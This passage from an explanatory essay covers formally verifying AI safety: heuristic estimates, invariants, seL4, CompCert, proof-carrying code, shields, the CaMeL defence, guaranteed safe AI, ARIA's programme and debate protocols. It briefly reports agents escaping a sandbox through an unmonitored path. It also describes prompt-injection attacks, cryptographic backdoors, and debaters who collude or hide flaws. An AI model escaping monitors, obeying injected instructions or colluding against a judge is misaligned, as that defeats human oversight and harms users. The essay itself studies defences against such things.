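Researchers understand only fragments of what large models do. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and say it is unclear whether current methods suffice for the most important failures. A gap in understanding makes the bound in a compact proof looser, so it cannot create false confidence in the accuracy figure, but it can create false confidence in a heuristic estimate. If a shared cause triggers all three conditions in the earlier example on one input in a billion, the true risk is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Separate tests of the three conditions would be unlikely to reveal this cause, because it would raise the measured rate of each by only 0.1 per cent.

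The centre replies that people need not be able to understand its explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network, and a program could build it up during training. If the program has access to the whole training process, it can record structure that would be hard to find afterwards. The centre conjectures that this need not take more computation than training, and considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

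Nobody has yet used a realistic model's internal structure to shorten proofs or improve estimates. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, so that methods for random networks could handle the random part. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

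Training a model to lower the estimate also rewards weights for which the estimate is too low, as well as weights that make catastrophe rarer. The centre's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training. Wu and colleagues have shown only that training on such estimates is possible, by teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

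Under the centre's main proposals, the estimator also does not have to check that an explanation is true. The centre argues that if the explaining program runs alongside training, accuracy on average over the randomness in training is enough. Requiring checkable explanations would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the size of the network, which the centre doubts is feasible. A developer who runs both programs may accept an unchecked explanation, but an outside auditor who receives only the weights has to trust the developer's explanation or find another. For a network with a cryptographic backdoor, an adequate explanation might have to include the secret key, which the auditor has no efficient way to find.

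## Building systems so that their safety is easier to prove

An auditor who receives only a network's weights has to reconstruct an explanation that nobody wrote down. A developer can avoid this by planning the proof together with the system. The hardness results allow this because they concern whole classes of systems, and a developer can choose a single system that has a proof. Kang and Kim recommend this approach for any system that contains an AI agent, so that its safety proof exists before deployment.

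### Proof by invariant

Suppose a warehouse robot runs along a straight track towards a wall. Every second, its controller sets a constant speed for the next second, which must be a whole number of metres per second and within 1 of the current speed. Let v be the robot's current speed and d its distance from the wall in metres. The safety property is that d never falls below 0.

Engineers usually prove such a property with an invariant, a statement that is true of every state the system can reach. According to Kang and Kim, the invariant has to be true in every initial state, stay true after every step, and rule out violations of the property.

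The statement d ≥ 0 does not work as an invariant, because a step can make it false. At speed 5 with 8 metres left, the robot has not hit the wall, but even full braking carries it another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres. The invariant has to leave room for braking:

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the distance the robot covers if it slows down by 1 every second until it stops. Now let the controller choose a new speed w only if

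d ≥ w(w + 1)/2

The proof then takes three short checks:

- At the start the robot stands still, so v is 0 and the invariant requires only that d is at least 0.
- After a step, the remaining distance is d − w. Since d was at least w(w + 1)/2, the remainder is at least w(w − 1)/2, which is the invariant for the new speed.
- For any whole number v, v(v − 1)/2 is at least 0, so the robot has not hit the wall.

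The controller also always has a permitted choice. Slowing down to v − 1 requires a distance of (v − 1)v/2, which the invariant guarantees, and a stationary robot can stay where it is.

These few lines of algebra cover runs of any length. Testing would have to cover as many as 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, sequences of choices for a single minute, because there are up to three choices each second. The proof avoids this because each check involves only one state or one step. The hard part was finding the right inequality, and in large programs that search is most of the work.

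### What verified software has cost

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what memory and hardware other programs can use. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel may do, then proved that every step of the C code corresponds to a step the specification allows. So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

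The developers made the proof easier by using a restricted subset of C and by writing a tool that generated both the code for data packed tightly into memory and the proofs about that code. They still needed more than 150 invariants, which took at least 80 per cent of the effort in the longer of the two main stages.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler with a bug can turn a program that someone has proved safe into an unsafe one. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes a compiler as verified if it comes with a proof that

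Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ C behaves as S does

for every source program S and compiled program C. The compiler may also report an error and produce nothing. Leroy points out that a compiler which always reports an error would count as verified, although it would be useless. This is the trivial verifier that rejects every system, in another form.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Proved property | The C code does only what the specification allows | The compiled code behaves as the source program does |
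| Size of the proof | 200,000 lines | 50,000 lines by 2011, about 100,000 by 2018, including the compiler itself |
| Labour | About 25 person-years in total, of which about 20 for the proof | 4 person-years by 2011, 6 by 2018 |
| Outside the original proof | Start-up code, assembly code, the compiler, the hardware | Parser, type-checker, assembler, linker |

The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof used about 27 lines for each line of code verified. Nearly half of the work on the proof went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and the developers estimated that proving a similar kernel would take only six person-years.

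The proofs seem to have made a practical difference. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who used about six years of processor time to look for errors in CompCert with randomly generated programs. In early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrongly translated code. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, because the proof assumes that some of its code is correct. They have also had to repair the proof whenever the kernel changed. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) had kept it up to date for almost a decade and knew of no other proof of this size that had been maintained.

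A program of ten million lines would need about 23,000 person-years of proof at the original rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. The true figure could be higher, because proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme. Ammann also cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. Engineers can therefore get strong guarantees for a small component that protects a larger system, even if verifying the rest would take too much work.

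### Cheap checking and proof-carrying code

Anyone who knows basic algebra can check the robot's invariant in a minute, though finding it takes some thought about braking. Greatest common divisors show the same difference between checking and finding. Suppose that an untrusted program reports 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35, and adds that

7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35

A program that gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 can supply the equation 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7 as evidence. Dividing each number by 7 confirms that 7 is a common divisor. The equation shows that every common divisor of 91 and 35 also divides 7, so none can be larger. A person can check both facts without knowing how the program found its answer. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to supply such evidence with its answers to this kind of problem.

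A machine-checked proof works the same way on a larger scale. The checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The length of the proof therefore limits how many steps checking takes, but the search for a proof has no such limit.

Proof-carrying code uses this difference to deal with untrusted suppliers. The recipient states a specification, such as "this app never reads memory outside its own area". The supplier sends the program C together with a proof π, and the recipient runs a checker that satisfies

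Check(C, π) = accept ⇒ C meets the specification

As Leroy explains, the recipient has to trust only the checker. The supplier might be dishonest or an AI system that nobody understands. If someone changes the program on the way so that it violates the specification, a sound checker will not accept it, whatever proof comes with it.

CompCert uses a related idea for some intricate optimisations that would be hard to prove correct for all programs. An unverified routine carries out the optimisation, and a small verified program called a validator checks that the result behaves like the original. If the validator cannot confirm this, the compiler reports an error. No algorithm can confirm every true equivalence, so the validator sometimes rejects a correct result. This makes the compiler less complete, but it remains sound.

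Gumbau Mezquita considers an agent that must attach a safety proof to each action. The verifier stays fast, but the agent can no longer take safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted length. How much this restricts the agent depends on the task. An agent that edits a database might find short proofs for almost everything it needs to do. An agent that gives medical advice can't start a proof, because it has no formal definition of harm.

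### AI systems that write verified programs

If AI systems could write the proofs, the labour cost of verified software might fall sharply. Whether the model is trustworthy matters little here, because a sound checker rejects its mistakes. (The checker itself can have bugs, as the Lean releases of summer 2026 showed.)

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and enough of a proof for a checker to accept it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs them written out, which probably explains part of the gap. On Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68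 to 96 per cent in about a year.

In that benchmark the model received the specification. VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in 2025, also tested whether models could write a specification from an ordinary description. The best general-purpose models wrote correct code for more than half the tasks and an adequate specification for about half, but completed fewer than 5 per cent of the proofs in a single attempt. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the proof rates are probably out of date.

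Even with better proof-writing, a good specification is still necessary. Suppose a model writes both a sorting program and its specification, "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and the checker cannot detect that this requirement is missing. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully.

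Program size also matters. Most benchmark tasks require a short function, whereas seL4 has thousands of lines whose invariants depend on one another. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working on its own, rewrote a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, almost twice the length of seL4, but produced no proofs. The programme aims to close the gap between how fast AI systems write software and how fast anyone can verify it.

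### Monitors and shields

Nothing in the robot's proof depends on how the controller chooses among the permitted speeds. A developer can therefore leave that choice to a neural network of any size. The network proposes a speed w, and a small program called a shield passes on

w if d ≥ w(w + 1)/2, and otherwise the next lower speed

(or 0 if the robot already stands still). The robot then never hits the wall, whatever the network outputs. The proof covers only the shield and the model of the robot's movement, so retraining the network does not invalidate the proof.

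A shield is a kind of monitor, a program that watches a system's actions and blocks those that a rule forbids. Unlike a guardrail with a trained classifier, it applies an explicit rule, which makes a proof possible. But the rule can also block safe actions. At speed 4 with 8 metres left, the robot has to brake, even if the wall is a gate that is about to open. More generally, Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent behind such a monitor loses every option that the monitor's language cannot express. A finer rule, with sensors that track the gate, would restore some of these options but make the proof longer.

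The guarantee also holds only if every path from the system to the outside world passes through the monitor. Kang and Kim note that if the paths are few enough to list, a developer can check each one. The developer then also has to justify the claim that the list is complete. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 used a path that its monitoring did not cover.

Language-model agents need a different kind of rule, because the danger often lies in the text they read. In an attack called prompt injection, an email or web page contains hidden instructions, such as a request to forward private files, and the model may obey them. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

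Suppose a user asks an agent to send the total of the latest invoice to the accountant. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message. A separate model, which cannot use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, although it can falsify the total. If the recipient's address came from the invoice instead of the user's contacts, the policy can stop the message.

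On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with this guarantee, while an unprotected agent of the same kind completed 84 per cent. This loss is small for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising attacks. But CaMeL's design conflicts with tasks in which the agent must decide its next step from what it reads, such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email". Someone also has to write the policy, and the guarantee covers only what that policy forbids. It does not establish that a summary is accurate or that advice is harmless.

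### World models and guaranteed safe AI

The robot's shield relied on a description of how the robot moves. David Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
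- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee does not have to be absolute. If W is a set of world models, one possible form is

Pr[violation in M] ≤ ε for every M in W

where ε is a small probability that someone has judged acceptable. Using a set of models allows for uncertainty about which one is correct. In the robot's case, suppose that the floor may be slippery, so that the brakes can fail in any second but never twice in a row. In the worst case, a robot at speed 4 then travels 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16 metres before it stops, instead of 6. The general formula changes from v(v − 1)/2 to v². A proof for this wider set of worlds protects against more accidents, but it forces the robot to keep much further from the wall.

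In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson questioned whether anyone could build world models good enough for the dangers that matter most. He argues that formal verification derives conclusions from a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set that a prover could use. Many serious threats are also too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to model its possible effects on the human body. Even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which sensors cannot supply in enough detail.

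*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers the partial reply that the world model need only be detailed enough for the specification and the setting. The model can also overstate the range of possible effects, as interval bounds overstate the range of a network's outputs. The robot's proof needs only an upper limit on the stopping distance, not a theory of friction. This works where engineers can justify such a limit. For DNA sequences, a model that allows for every effect nobody has ruled out might classify almost every new sequence as dangerous, and the verifier would then approve almost nothing.

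Another reply is to learn the world model from experience and measure its errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier research in which the error introduced by the simplification was measurable. A proof could then include an allowance for this error, much as Murray's method allows for rounding. However, the error may be far larger in unfamiliar conditions than in those where it was measured, so the proof would have the same limits as testing. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, adds that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action, and later updates can preserve them.

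Ammann proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the world model, and describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. If the robot's brakes fail twice in a row, the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies, but by then the robot may be too close to stop. The check therefore helps most when the model fails gradually or when a safe fallback remains available. Dickson's objection is thus strongest for AI systems that act freely in society, and weaker for machines with few moving parts and well-understood failures. It hardly applies to claims about software alone, because the program is already a formal object.

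### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control what other AI systems may do. ARIA intended to try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and set aside £18 million for the machine-learning research it required.

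ARIA cancelled that research in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

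Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her May 2026 plan, she explains that the programme also changed because an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to verify important software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA accepts further applications in quarterly cycles, the current one closing on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

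The programme has postponed the part of its plan that needed models of the physical world and kept the part that has worked before. ARIA does not present this as a concession to critics such as Dickson, and Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Such a firewall could reduce the damage that a hostile AI system can do, even if nobody can prove anything about that system.

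Ammann leaves open how much the programme can rely on AI systems that are not fully aligned. A checker can reject a false proof, but an AI assistant that helps write a specification could omit an important requirement. Recipients of a proof also need evidence that it applies to the version of the system they are using.

### Checking a stronger prover

A checker needs a written proof, but for some safe networks every proof may be too long to write. Interactive proofs offer a way around this by letting a verifier with little computing time question a prover with unlimited time, without trusting its answers.

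The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, shows how this can work. Suppose a system reads n bits, and a polynomial g equals 1 on every input that leads to a violation and 0 on every other input. The system is safe if the sum of g over all 2ⁿ inputs is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than 2ⁿ, so that a positive number of violations cannot reduce to 0.

Take two bits, a and b, with g(a, b) = a(1 − b). The input (1, 0) leads to a violation, so the true sum is 1, but a dishonest prover claims it is 0.

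1. The verifier asks for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The true formula is a, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support the claim, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 1 − 2a, whose values add up to 0.
2. The verifier chooses a random number for a, say 5. The false formula gives −9, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −9. The true sum is 5.
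3. The verifier asks for g(5, b) as a formula in b. The prover has to lie again, for instance with −9 + 9b.
4. The verifier chooses a random number for b, say 7, and computes g(5, 7) = −30. The false formula gives 54, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A false formula can agree with the true one at only a few numbers, and the prover cannot predict which number the verifier will choose. If g has degree at most k in each variable, a false claim survives with probability at most

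nk / p

The logic puzzles behind the NP-completeness proof fit this protocol because one can write each clause as a small polynomial and multiply the polynomials together. For a puzzle with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, the verifier covers all 2³⁰⁰ assignments in polynomial time, and the probability of a wrong approval is about 10⁻⁸⁵. If the system is safe, an honest prover always gets it approved. In 1990, Adi Shamir showed that such protocols exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

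This is consistent with the hardness results, because the prover does the work that the verifier avoids. An honest prover has to compute sums over as many as 2³⁰⁰ terms, and nobody expects an AI system to do that for the hardest puzzles. The protocol helps when the prover has a shortcut, or when the computation is too long for the verifier but feasible for the prover. The verifier also needs the system and its specification in a form it can turn into a polynomial.

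Debate replaces the algebra with a second prover. Suppose an agent has made 1,048,576 payments, and one AI system, Alice, states their total. A second system, Bob, disputes it. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and a judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and Bob chooses a half to dispute. After 20 rounds of halving, a single payment remains, and the judge looks up only that one. If Alice's total is correct, she can give correct subtotals throughout and win.

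Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for AI safety in 2018. They showed that if both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle the same large class of problems as in Shamir's theorem. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Bob can tell which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and colleagues described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could construct a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate.
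- Alice and Bob really compete. If they cooperate, Bob can dispute the wrong half on purpose.
- Training produces debaters that play close to optimally, which a theorem about optimal play does not guarantee.
- The judge decides the last step correctly.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that addresses arguments with hidden flaws. One system breaks a claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. Their guarantee holds only if small changes in these estimates do not overturn the conclusion, so it does not cover some valid arguments.

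Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot work in general, because any supervisor able to audit a general system must be equally general and would need its own supervisor. Interactive proofs show that a much weaker verifier can sometimes be enough if the stronger system has to justify its claims, but this result covers problems solvable with limited memory, not Gumbau Mezquita's undecidable questions about unlimited self-modification. Debate has a more immediate difficulty with claims about harm. The last step of the debate may be a single sentence of medical advice, and the judge has no record in which to look up whether it is harmful, as it might for a claim about a payment.
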